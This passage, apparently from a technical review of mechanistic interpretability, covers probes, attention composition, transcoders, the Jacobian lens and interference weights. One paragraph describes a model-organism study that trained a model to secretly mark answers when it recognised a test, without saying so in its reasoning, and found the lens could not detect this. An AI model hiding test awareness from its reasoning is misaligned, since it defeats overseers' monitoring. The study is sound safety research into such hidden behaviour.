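The activity is therefore strongly positive when h points along r_gate + r_up and strongly negative when it points along r_gate − r_up. For this reason, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, treat these as the neuron's two effective read-in directions.

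In an attention head, queries and keys work in pairs. A head at position i gives position j the score

h_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K h_j / √d

where d is the head's dimension. If a property adds p to the vector at position i, the score for position j changes by pᵀW_QᵀW_K h_j / √d. This steers attention only if the change differs between positions, since the softmax cancels anything added to every score. Suppose a head has two positions to choose from, with equal scores. If a plural subject raises both scores by 3, each position still gets 50% of the attention. If it raises only the first, that position gets 95%. So W_Q p can be large without steering anything, and we also need to know what is in the keys. On the key side, a property at position j changes that position's score by an amount that depends on the query.

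Most recent models also rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, a method called RoPE, so no single matrix W_QᵀW_K describes the head. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) shows the effect in a model that predicts protein sequences, which usually start with the amino acid methionine. Several earlier heads together build a query that marks the first position, and one head in layer 6 uses it for the final readout. When the researchers patched in a query, the model predicted methionine 93% of the time if both the content and the rotation were right, 34% if only the content was right, and 1% if only the rotation was right.

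The value and output matrices are simpler to compare with p. For each unit of attention, a head adds W_O W_V p to the residual stream at the attending position. If this vector is parallel to p, the head copies the property there in the same form. If it points in another direction, the head still moves the information, but a probe trained on the earlier layer may no longer detect it.

### Neurons for places, dates and board squares

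Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of places, people and artworks through the Llama-2 models and fitted linear probes for latitude, longitude and date. In the largest model, the probes accounted for 91% of the variation in the location of places around the world. They then searched for neurons whose input or output weights had a high cosine similarity with a probe's direction. To check these neurons, they projected the activations onto the neurons' weights and compared the results with the true coordinates. For one neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7b, the projections had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books.

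This check is more convincing than the cosine alone. Any search for a best match also needs a baseline. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares the directions in which components write with the rows of the unembedding, and subtracts the best cosine that a random direction achieves in the same search. After this correction, the only directions that match a row better than chance are in the last third of the layers.

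Gurnee and Tegmark also held the layer-19 neuron at various values while giving the model prompts saying that a work "was written in 19". This could change the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book. For comparison, they held nine other neurons from the same layer at fixed values. Such an experiment shows a potential effect, since the neuron might never reach those values without intervention.

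Gurnee and Tegmark tested the neurons' effect by setting them to zero while the model processed Wikipedia articles. Zeroing one of the space neurons raised the loss by as much as 2.1, on a climate classification code, which cut the probability of the right token to about an eighth. Most of the ten worst cases for that neuron concerned climate. The pattern was less clear for the layer-19 time neuron, where only two of the ten worst cases were digits of a year and most were parts of titles. Gurnee and Tegmark listed only the worst cases and included no ordinary neurons for comparison, so it is hard to tell how specialised these neurons are. They expected most features to be spread over many neurons and regarded the performance of single neurons as a lower bound.

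In a board game, it is easier to work out what a neuron should detect. Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained to predict legal Othello moves from the moves so far. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023), Nanda found that linear probes could read the whole board if they classified pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. He then compared the probes' directions with the read-in weights of neuron 1393 in layer 5. The neuron seemed to respond when C0 was empty, D1 held an opponent's piece and E2 held one of the player's own, which is a position where playing at C0 captures the piece on D1.

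The probes' directions accounted for 64% of this neuron's read-in weights. By chance, 124 directions in a 512-dimensional stream would account for about 24%. In the positions that activated the neuron most, D1 always held an opponent's piece and E2 always held the player's own. But the neuron was inactive in many other positions with the same arrangement, so it must also depend on something else. The neuron also slightly raised the logit for playing at D1, which is impossible when D1 is occupied. Nanda intervened on the residual stream rather than on this neuron. When he reversed the probe's direction for a square, the model's predictions largely shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board, though the size of the change needed some tuning. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) later reported the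 same kind of control using simple vector arithmetic.

Both searches covered output weights as well as input weights. A neuron whose output weights match the direction helps to build it, but we need a match with the input weights to say that a neuron reads it. For example, some of Othello-GPT's layer-3 neurons had output weights with a cosine of about 0.3 to the probes for which player's piece was on a square, so they probably helped to work out the board state.

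The neurons that write a feature can also be misidentified. Several layer-4 neurons seemed to write that particular squares were empty, which puzzled Nanda because the model could have computed this much earlier. Their output weights had cosines of 0.8 to 0.9 with the unembedding, an even closer match than with the probe. Legal moves are always on empty squares, so the probe, which Nanda had fitted after layer 6, had partly learned to detect the moves that the model was about to predict.

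Because the residual stream is a sum, we can calculate how much each earlier component contributed to a neuron's input. If those components wrote c₁, c₂ and so on, a neuron with read-in weights r receives the sum r·c₁ + r·c₂ + …. *Reverse-Engineering the Retrieval Process in GenIR Models* (2025) uses this to trace the inputs of late MLP neurons in a model that searches for documents, and finds that the largest contributions come from early MLPs. If we replace r with a probe's filter, the same sum gives each component's contribution to the probe's score.

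### Channels between attention heads

Elhage and colleagues proposed a way to find connections between heads without choosing a property first. Let W_QK = W_QᵀW_K and W_OV = W_O W_V. For an earlier head 1 and a later head 2, their three composition scores are

Q-composition = ‖W_QK,2ᵀ W_OV,1‖ / (‖W_QK,2‖ ‖W_OV,1‖)

K-composition = ‖W_QK,2 W_OV,1‖ / (‖W_QK,2‖ ‖W_OV,1‖)

V-composition = ‖W_OV,2 W_OV,1‖ / (‖W_OV,2‖ ‖W_OV,1‖)

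where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. They measure how strongly the later head's queries, keys and values read what the earlier head can write. Replacing W_OV,1 with a pattern p gives a version for a single decoded direction.

Elhage and colleagues subtracted the score expected for random matrices of the same shape. In a two-layer model without MLPs, the scores revealed K-composition between a head that attends to the previous token and several "induction heads", which continue repeated sequences. A bug in their software had hidden some other connections. The corrected scores showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) follows K-composition scores through the training of another two-layer model, where the scores track the formation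 of induction heads.

The scores worked less well in larger models. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) calculated them for GPT-2 Small, using pairs of heads that earlier experiments had shown to interact. These pairs did not reliably score higher than random ones.

A score that compares two whole heads can hide a match in a single direction. GPT-2 Small has a 768-dimensional residual stream and 64-dimensional heads. If one head writes equally strongly in 64 random directions and another reads equally strongly from 64 random directions, their score will be about 0.036. If the second head reads one of the first head's directions perfectly, the score rises only to 0.039, because the other 63 directions dominate it. Scoring that direction alone against the second head gives 0.125.

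Merullo and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which splits a head's matrix into components that each read one direction and write one direction. They studied sentences like "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, inhibition heads stop a later mover head from attending to John and copying his name. For one of the 64 components of an inhibition head in layer 8, the composition score with the mover head's queries was five standard deviations above the average. Another connection, through values, used two components. The researchers did not find a similarly small set of components for a third connection, through keys.

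Removing the best-matching component from one inhibition head usually reduced the mover head's preference for attending to Mary over John by 7% to 14%, but made little difference for one of the four heads. Keeping only the best-matching component of each head reduced the preference from about 0.7 to 0.3. Keeping only the component in which each head wrote most strongly reduced it to 0.04. As in Semedo's recordings from V1 and V2, the strongest signal was not the one that mattered most for the receiver.

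Merullo and colleagues also replaced a head's whole output with multiples of its component's direction. The sign of the multiple determined whether the mover head avoided the first or the second name in the sentence. Random heads and other components did not have this effect. Copying the signal between paired sentences removed 97.5% of the model's average preference for the right name, but reversed its answer only 35% of the time. These experiments show that the channel affects the output, but the researchers already knew which heads to examine. When they searched the weights for other heads connected to the mover head, they found one in layer 8 that nobody had linked to it, but they had to run the model on text to form an idea of what it did.

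The inputs can also make a few components dominate. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) splits each attention score into 64 parts and finds that a handful often account for nearly the whole score. Inspecting the matrix alone would not identify these parts, because they are not simply the ones with the largest singular values.

More recent work supports checking queries, keys and values separately. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) compares the weights of ten later heads with the direction that a pair of mover heads writes. Alignment with a later head's query weights predicted how strongly that head responded to changes in the pair (rank correlation 0.82). The correlations for key and value weights were about −0.25, which is not significant with ten heads. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) finds a connection through keys instead. Certain "decision heads" read a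 key direction, and the earlier heads whose outputs best matched it were generally several layers before the decision heads. Patching also had its strongest effects in those layers.

### Connections between learned features

The weights of a neuron that responds to several unrelated things are hard to interpret, so researchers often train a transcoder, which replaces an MLP with a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has an encoder vector, which reads from the residual stream, and decoder vectors, which write to it. The dot product of one feature's decoder vector and a later feature's encoder vector measures the connection between them.

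Palit, Draye and colleagues used transcoders in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) to trace which features contributed to a probe's score and, separately, which contributed to the next token. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features found only in the probe trace reduced a toxicity probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing the features found only in the next-token trace changed the token every time and left the average score at 101.8. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the token 25% of the time.

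The experiment identifies features that contribute to the model's toxicity direction, but we would need a separate search to find the components that read it. The results therefore don't show that the model leaves the direction unused. The analysis excluded every feature that contributed to both the probe's score and the next token, and removing those shared features changed the token in 38% of cases. It also covered only the next token, and later positions might read the direction too.

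Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, read connections between features throughout image classifiers. Large weights often joined features that rarely occurred together, so the researchers multiplied each weight by how often both features were active. To test the result, they removed the ten most important features for each of 50 kinds of object and measured the classifiers' accuracy:

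| How they chose the ten features | CLIP | DINO | Supervised ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 60% | 76% | 70% |
| At random | 66% | 73% | 66% |
| Weights alone | 48% | 67% | 60% |
| Co-activation alone | 50% | 72% | 62% |
| Weights times co-activation | 22% | 62% | 44% |

Removing random features from CLIP raised its accuracy by six points, so small differences in the table may be noise. The combined measure still did best by a wide margin in CLIP and the supervised model. Chen and colleagues could identify from the weights alone which features could influence each other, but they needed images to find out which could do so often.

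A transcoder's weights are not the model's own. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 transcoders for language models and found that some features closely matched a single MLP neuron in both their read and write directions, with cosines above 0.6 or 0.7. In late layers, these features accounted for about half or more of all feature activity. The remaining features varied more across retrainings of the transcoder and matched the MLP's response to small input changes less closely. A connection to one of them may therefore reflect the transcoder more than the model.

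### One strong reader or many weak ones

When a neuron's input correlates strongly with a probe's output, the neuron is reading the information that the probe decodes. This answers worry 1, that only the experimenter's decoder reads it. The correlation doesn't show that the neuron affects the network's output, so the best of these studies also intervened.

Failing to find a match shows much less than finding one, because many neurons that each match weakly can together have a larger effect than one that matches well. Suppose that a plural subject moves the residual stream by 1 along its pattern, and that every neuron involved is active and has read-in weights of length 1. One neuron has a cosine of 0.5 with the pattern, so its activity rises by 0.5. Another 400 neurons have cosines of 0.025, so their activity rises by 10 in total. If each unit of activity raises the logit of "are" by 0.2,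 the single neuron adds 0.1 and the 400 together add 2. Starting from even odds between "are" and "is", the single neuron alone would bring "are" to 52%, and the 400 alone would bring it to 88%.

The 400 neurons have this much effect only if they push the logit in the same direction. If each were equally likely to raise or lower it, their combined effect would typically be about √400 × 0.025 × 0.2 = 0.1, the same as the single neuron's.

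To measure the joint effect of these neurons, we have to multiply what each active neuron reads by its effect on the output and add the signed results. Searching for large cosines would not find them, because in 4,096 dimensions about 1,800 of a layer's 16,384 neurons would have an absolute cosine of at least 0.025 by chance. Ablating them one at a time would hardly help either, since each changes the logit by only 0.005.

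## Following a direction through all later layers

Suppose a plural subject moves the residual stream along a direction p. Neuron A reads p and raises the logit of "are" by 0.5 per unit of movement. A later neuron, B, has a read-in weight of zero along p, but it reads what A writes and lowers the logit by 0.4 per unit of movement along p. The total effect is an increase of 0.1 per unit. If we only compared p with the read-in weights of every later component, we would find A but miss B, and so expect an effect five times too large.

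### Adding up every path

A derivative solves this problem for small changes. Call each layer's attention heads one block and its MLP another. On a given text, let D_k be the matrix that turns a small change in block k's input into the resulting change in its output. Since each block adds its output to the stream, a small change leaves the block multiplied by I + D_k, where I is the identity matrix. After n blocks the result is

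(I + D_n) … (I + D_2)(I + D_1) = I + (all the D_k) + (all products of two) + …

The first term, I, is the direct path to the unembedding and the only term the logit lens includes. The single D_k terms are effects through one block, and the products are effects through chains such as A and B. After layer 2 of Qwen3-8B there are 66 blocks, so there are 2⁶⁶ paths, about 74 billion billion, not counting routes through other token positions. Backpropagation, the method used to calculate derivatives during training, computes the whole product without listing the paths.

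Contributions with opposite signs cancel in this calculation just as they do in the model. The calculation would therefore correctly add up the contributions of the 400 weakly matching neurons from the earlier example, whether they pushed the logit the same way or mostly cancelled.

### The Jacobian lens

A Jacobian is a matrix of such derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is how much the i-th number in the final vector changes for each unit of change in the j-th number of an earlier vector. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, uses Jacobians to find out what an activation disposes a model to say. The researchers ran a thousand sequences of 128 tokens through the model and averaged:

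J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

The average covers all the sequences, all positions t, and all positions t′ at or after t, because attention can carry a change to later tokens. This gives one matrix for each layer. To read an activation h, they replace all the later layers with J and apply the model's usual final steps:

scores = softmax(W_U norm(Jh))

Here W_U is the unembedding and norm is the final normalisation. They call this the Jacobian lens. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they studied most, they took the "final" vector from the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier.

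If u is a token's row in the unembedding, then u·Jh = (Jᵀu)·h. The vector Jᵀu, which we can call the token's lens vector, works like the read-in weights of a single neuron that stands in for the rest of the network. Multiplying it by the pattern of any decoded property, as we did with a neuron's weights, gives the property's average effect on that token's logit, ignoring normalisation.

A lens vector is a filter, but Gurnee and colleagues also use lens vectors as patterns when they add them to activations to change what the model is processing. This can work because moving an activation along a filter changes the filter's output.

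Researchers fit the tuned lens to predict the model's output, so it can use anything correlated with that output. On one prompt, Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars before answering "red". The Jacobian lens gave "color", "Mars" and "red" at successive depths, while the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards. In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens only because of its bias term, which is the same for every input.

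Gurnee and colleagues mention a theorem, Stein's lemma, that shows when fitting and differentiating would agree. If the activations x follow a Gaussian distribution and an output g depends on nothing else, then

average of ∂g/∂x = Σ⁻¹ Cov(x, g)

The right-hand side is the set of weights that a linear regression would find for predicting g from x. In a transformer, the activations aren't Gaussian and the output also depends on activations at other positions. This dependence on other positions is the same problem we met with arousal in V1 and V2, where regression gave a weight of 0.5 to a connection that didn't exist. A derivative would have given zero because it holds everything else fixed.

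Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In one reply, Neel Nanda, who did the Othello-GPT work described earlier, gives a more intuitive explanation. Regression estimates what the model will probably be processing at the final layer, given that it is now processing basketball, so the result includes associations that the later layers have yet to compute. The derivative measures what would change if the basketball signal were very slightly stronger, which is too small a change to set off that further processing.

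The Jacobian lens is worse than both other lenses at predicting the next token through most of the model, but it is better at finding directions that affect the output. On questions that require an unstated intermediate step, removing the Jacobian lens's vector for that step changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing either other lens's vector for it.

### How much of a decoded direction matters

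This lets us divide a decoded direction into a part that the later layers turn into words and a part that they don't. Gurnee and colleagues tried it on two-step questions, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model has to get from webs to spiders to answer "8", but the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

They first swapped concepts using lens vectors alone. Let V be a matrix whose columns are the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant". The amounts of each in an activation are c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, and the swap is

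h_new = h + V(c_swapped − c)

This swaps the two amounts and leaves everything perpendicular to both vectors unchanged. After the swap, the model answered "6". Across 50 such questions, with random substitutes from the same category, the swap produced the answer matching the substitute 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

Swapping the concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence against the idea that the vector for "ant" simply contains some of the vector for "6", because both swaps should then work at the same depth.

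The researchers then found directions for the intermediate concepts without using the lens. For each concept they averaged the activations over prompts that implied it in different ways, and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They approximated each of these directions as a sum of 25 lens vectors with non-negative weights. This lens part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the direction's variance. On 90 questions, they swapped one part or the other:

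| What they swapped | Answers that followed the swap |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| Lens part of the decoded directions | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held at its normal value | 6% |

So the smaller part of the decoded direction accounted for most of the effect on the answer. The last row suggests that even the remainder affected the answer mostly by causing later layers to write the concept in the lens format.

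### Amplification and relaying

A derivative gives the total effect but doesn't identify the components responsible. Gurnee and colleagues therefore went back to the weights. They fed a single direction of length 1 into the next layer's MLP and measured the length of the output. Dividing by the median output for random directions gives the direction's gain:

gain(v) = ‖MLP(v)‖ / median of ‖MLP(random direction)‖

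The gain of lens vectors was near 1 in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, rose to about 10 in the middle layers, and fell again near the end. The directions in which individual MLP neurons write had a gain near 1 throughout, so a direction doesn't have a large gain just because the model writes in it.

The amplification doesn't seem to come from just a few neurons. The researchers compared each neuron's read-in weights with lens vectors and an equal number of neuron directions from an adjacent layer. The closest match was a lens vector for about 15% of neurons in the early layers and 60% to 65% in the middle ones. These comparisons use plain cosines, which have the drawbacks discussed earlier, but they suggest that many neurons read in the lens format.

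Butlin, Shiller and colleagues from Eleos AI Research object in their commentary that some of this may follow from how the lens selects its vectors. It selects directions with large effects on the output, so we should expect those directions to have large effects inside the model too, perhaps by quite different mechanisms. This is a good reason not to treat the gain as independent evidence that the model has a common format. Still, a direction could have a large effect on the output through the direct path alone, without the next MLP amplifying it.

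To find heads that relay lens vectors between token positions, the researchers measured how much each head's combined value and output matrix, W_OV, amplified the vectors. They also measured whether it copied them faithfully, so that W_OV v was closer to v than to the other lens vectors. They called the 1% of middle-layer heads that did best on both measures "broadcast heads". When they repeated the search with randomly rotated lens vectors or with the directions that MLP neurons write, even the best heads scored much lower.

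They then set the output of the broadcast heads to zero and compared the result with removing equally many random heads from the same layers:

| Measure | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25 lens tokens still in the top 25, in the most affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the most likely next token changed | 5% | 2% |

Removing the broadcast heads affected the lens's readings much more than the model's next-token predictions. Most of these predictions evidently don't depend on the information the heads carry, but some tasks do. In one test, the researchers added a concept's lens vector to the activations on the user's message and asked the model to report any thought it detected. Removing the broadcast heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while removing random heads did not reduce it.

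Butlin and colleagues point out that the scores used to select the heads are averages over many lens vectors. A head could get a good score by relaying some concepts well and others not at all, or by relaying many of them imperfectly.

In other measurements on the weights, the lens vectors matched attention's value and output matrices much more strongly than its query and key matrices. This suggests that heads mainly move the information in these vectors between positions, and rely on it less to determine where to attend.

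If many later components read the same vector, changing it should change the answers to many questions. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "France" vector for the "China" vector in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to match. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one answer. This argument is convincing for countries, where 42 of 48 swaps produced the right new answer. But across countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps did, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. None of the 48 swaps of number words worked at normal strength.

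### One fact, two routes

The same information can affect a model's output in the lens format for one task and in some other way for another. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with eight short passages of prose. The language of each passage was obvious from the text, but the passage never named it. They gave Sonnet 4.5 four kinds of task that depended on the language, and swapped the lens vector for the true language with that of another. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French":

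| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

The second task represents a group of questions that require the model to use the language's identity. For example, the swap changed the model's answer from "Hola" to "Bonjour" when the researchers asked for the word for "hello", and from "Peseta" to "Franc" when they asked for the currency before the euro. For the last task, they had inserted a French sentence into the Spanish text. Across the eight passages, answers to the first two kinds of task followed the swap on essentially every trial, while answers to the other two hardly changed.

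The name of the language appeared in the lens's readings about equally often in all four tasks. So even with a lens built from the model's own derivatives, we can't tell from the readings whether the model is using a concept in a particular task. The derivatives show what a direction does on average, and the swap was necessary to find out what it did in each task.

The researchers applied the swap only to the question's tokens, so when the model continued the text, attention heads could still have read the language from the passage's tokens, possibly even in the lens format. The unchanged continuation shows that the model didn't depend on the altered vectors, but it doesn't show that the model used a different format.

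A second experiment partly fills this gap. The researchers showed the model 11 passages in which every line had about the same number of characters. When the model continued one of them, it started new lines at about the right column, so it must have been using the line length. Yet no numbers appeared among the lens's top readings. When the researchers asked for the line length instead, numbers did appear, and the model answered "46". Replacing every number in the forties with the corresponding one in the sixties, at all positions, changed the answer to "65". When they asked for the number's first letter, the same swap changed the answer from "F" to "S".

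The swap didn't change where the model broke its lines, but this is weak evidence because the lens's readings contained no numbers to swap. The better evidence is that the model kept to the line length even though the lens's readings showed no sign of it. A researcher who looked only at the lens would have missed a quantity that the model was using.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache write that swapping contents in this way "remains a dream for neuroscientists". They helped develop the theory that the brain broadcasts a small selection of its information to many specialised systems. They compare the limits on what the model can report with findings in people, such as visual illusions that change what someone reports seeing but not necessarily how they move.

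How a model uses a vector can also depend on the layer. Gurnee and colleagues wrote 63 sentences that implied something without naming it, such as France in a sentence about croissants and the Louvre. They asked the model to name either the country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector in the earlier middle layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. Removing the vector in later layers made "France" less likely under both instructions. If the researchers had only asked the model to name the country, they might have concluded that it did not use the vector in the earlier layers.

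### What the lens misses

The gain measurements feed a direction into an MLP on its own, which never happens when the model processes text. The earlier neuron with a threshold of 5, for instance, would not fire if a plural subject were its only input, but would fire if another signal added 4. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the real gain may depend on what else is in the activations. Averaging the Jacobian over many texts can also hide a use that is rare or has opposite effects in different contexts.

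The lens also has only one vector for each token, and many concepts have no token of their own. It shows "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, as two separate words. For longer words it may show only a fragment, such as "phot" for "photosynthesis". This limit might also explain why the swaps of number words failed, since the model may represent small numbers in directions that don't match the lens vectors for their names. Alternatively, the model may calculate with small numbers by a route the lens doesn't cover. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

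The lens readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. Those layers may contain little that the model could put into words, or a single average matrix may be too crude to summarise so many later layers. Either way, later layers may still use a property that the lens doesn't detect at layer 2. Even in the middle layers, the lens vectors active at any one position account for less than 10% of the variance in the activations, and the line-length experiment shows that the model can use information in the rest.

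Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, give an example of the Jacobian lens missing something that later appeared in a model's output. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They tried 22 ways of using the lens to predict the sign from earlier activations, and none worked reliably. However, they had calculated the lens on the original model, and fine-tuning may have changed how the later layers used the activations.

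Nanda and two colleagues tried to reproduce some of Anthropic's results on another open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 prompts to calculate the lens. They succeeded on tasks that involved translation or spelling mistakes, and found a weak positive effect when they swapped the concept the model was about to name. They could not replicate the results on planning rhymes and multi-step arithmetic, and Nanda thinks this may be because they made mistakes in their experiments or because the model is less capable.

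Their result on two-step factual questions is more relevant to use. Swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better, so they couldn't show that the model was using the intermediate step. Nanda suspects that their questions were too easy and that the vectors for pairs such as "France" and "Paris" were too closely related. He doesn't report testing MLP gain, broadcast heads or the language swap.

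## Large connections that do no useful work

A later component with a large weight along a property's pattern receives that property as input, but training did not necessarily create the connection because it was useful. A transformer has far more connections than training can set independently, and some of the largest are by-products of others.

### More connections than the residual stream can hold

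In a model with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, the direct path from the current token to the next-token logits has one virtual weight for each pair of tokens, about 16.8 million in all. These weights come from multiplying the embedding by the unembedding. If the residual stream has 256 dimensions, the two matrices together contain only 2.1 million numbers, so training can't choose each virtual weight separately. For example, if training strengthens the connection from "IN" to "E" by moving the embedding of "IN" along u_E, the unembedding row for "E", the logit of every other token k also changes, in proportion to u_E·u_k.

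These side effects add up. Suppose the unembedding rows have length 1 and point in random directions, and "IN" should raise the logits of 100 tokens by 1 each. If its embedding is the sum of those 100 rows, a typical unrelated token's logit changes by about √100/√256 ≈ 0.6. Among the 4,000 or so unrelated tokens, the largest increase is about 2.2, more than twice the intended increase. Training can reduce the largest side effects, but with 256 numbers per token it can't remove them all.

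Chris Olah named this problem "weight superposition" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). Superposition is the use of overlapping directions to represent more features than there are dimensions, where a feature is a property that the model represents. When features overlap, so do the connections between them. By Olah's formula, an intended weight of 1 from feature i to feature j also adds

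(overlap of i and k) × (overlap of j and l)

to the connection from feature k to feature l. Two overlaps of 0.5 would add 0.25.

Olah noted that the addition can sometimes help. A connection from "cat" to "purr" might spill over into one from "kitten" to "purring", which the model could use. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes a similar effect in features, where the overlap between two that tend to occur together can strengthen the signal. An interference weight is therefore one that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, however it arose.

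### A toy model with a known answer

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied a network small enough for them to know which connections it ought to have. It squeezes 100 features into 20 dimensions and then tries to recover them:

x′ = max(0, WᵀWx + b)

The ideal network would connect each feature only to itself, so 100 of the 10,000 virtual weights in WᵀW are useful and the other 9,900 are by-products.

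A smaller case shows why a network can still work with such connections. Five features lie in two dimensions like the corners of a pentagon, so each has a connection of 1 to itself, 0.31 to its two neighbours and −0.81 to the other two. With a bias of −0.31, switching on one feature gives 0.69 at its own output and 0 at the others, so the connections between features do no harm beyond requiring a bias. But the arrangement works only if features are rarely active together, because when features 1 and 3 are both on, their outputs fall to 0 and the output for feature 2, which is off, rises to 0.31.

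Olah and colleagues trained the 100-feature network twice from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the by-products in one network were unrelated to those in the other. The researchers then made the problem harder, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and random connections between different features. In this version, useful weights and by-products overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not separate them.

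Interference can be defined in two ways. The first is the observed weight minus the ideal weight, so if the ideal is 1 and we observe 1.3, the interference is 0.3. Under the second, we remove the whole weight and check whether the network does worse. If it does, the weight of 1.3 counts as useful. Nobody knows the ideal weights of a real language model, but we can try removing the observed ones.

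Olah and colleagues described all this as very preliminary. They suggested that people concerned with AI alignment might be able to ignore interference weights, but they weren't fully convinced. These weights are real connections, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail.

### A language model written out as virtual weights

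In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for large weights that do no useful work in a one-layer transformer trained on English text and code. The model had a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters. They left out normalisation so that they could multiply the model's matrices together exactly, and they replaced the MLP with a transcoder with 4,096 features.

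They then wrote out every connection between tokens, positions, features and logits:

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Token or position → logit | 21.0 million |
| Token or position → feature | 21.0 million |
| Feature → logit | 16.8 million |
| Token or position → attention head → logit | 83.9 million |
| Token or position → attention head → feature | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions that determine attention | 104.9 million |

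There are about 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times the number of parameters. With a correction for the transcoder's errors, they reproduce the original model's output exactly.

To find out which of them matter, Turner and colleagues measured two things. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Var_p(a)

Here a lists what the weight adds to each logit, and Var_p is the variance of those amounts, weighted by the model's output probabilities p. It is a variance because adding the same amount to every logit would change nothing. The formula uses the Fisher information to approximate the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between the probabilities with and without the weight. Its units are nats, the same as those of the loss. For a weight w that affects a single logit, it becomes

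effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the activity of the weight's source and p is the probability of the token it affects.

A large weight can be ineffective because its source is rarely active or because its target is never a plausible next token. Suppose a weight of 1 raises the logit of a token with a probability of 0.5, and a weight of 2 from the same source raises that of a token with a probability of 0.0001. When the source is active, the smaller weight is about 625 times as effective. A weight may also join features that are hardly ever active together, as in the image classifiers described earlier. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found many weights that went unused across millions of tokens. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, make the same distinction for features by multiplying the overlap between two directions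 by how often and how strongly both features are active.

Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when a weight is absent. For a weight that affects one logit, removing it changes the loss at each position by

log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + (sw if the token is the right answer, otherwise 0)

Removing the weight of 1 on the token with a probability of 0.5 raises the loss by 0.62 when that token is right and lowers it by 0.38 when it is wrong. If the token is right half the time, as the model predicts, the weight lowers the loss by 0.12 on average, which is almost the same as its effectiveness. A weight can be harmful only if the model's probabilities differ from the true frequencies, because if they matched exactly, any change would make the predictions worse.

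### From "IN" to "utions"

In Turner and colleagues' main example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" raises the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

In the formula, the second term is always zero because "utions" is never the right answer when this weight is active. The first term is negative for any positive weight, so removing the weight would lower the loss every time.

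The harm is small, because other paths almost always make "utions" unlikely. The weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped out of the top few and "E" came second, behind "T". The other leading continuations were also in capitals.

This is good evidence of interference because it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of a feature. Both ends of the connection are tokens, so we can check in the training data whether one follows the other. The connection also affects the output without being useful.

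For one feature, which responded to Chinese text, the largest weights were the useful ones. They went to the full stop used in Chinese and to the bytes with which Chinese characters begin, and ranking the weights by effectiveness hardly changed the list. Another feature responded to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights went to Arabic-script tokens. Ranking by effectiveness moved those down, though some harmful weights remained among the most effective.

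### Two position inputs that cancel

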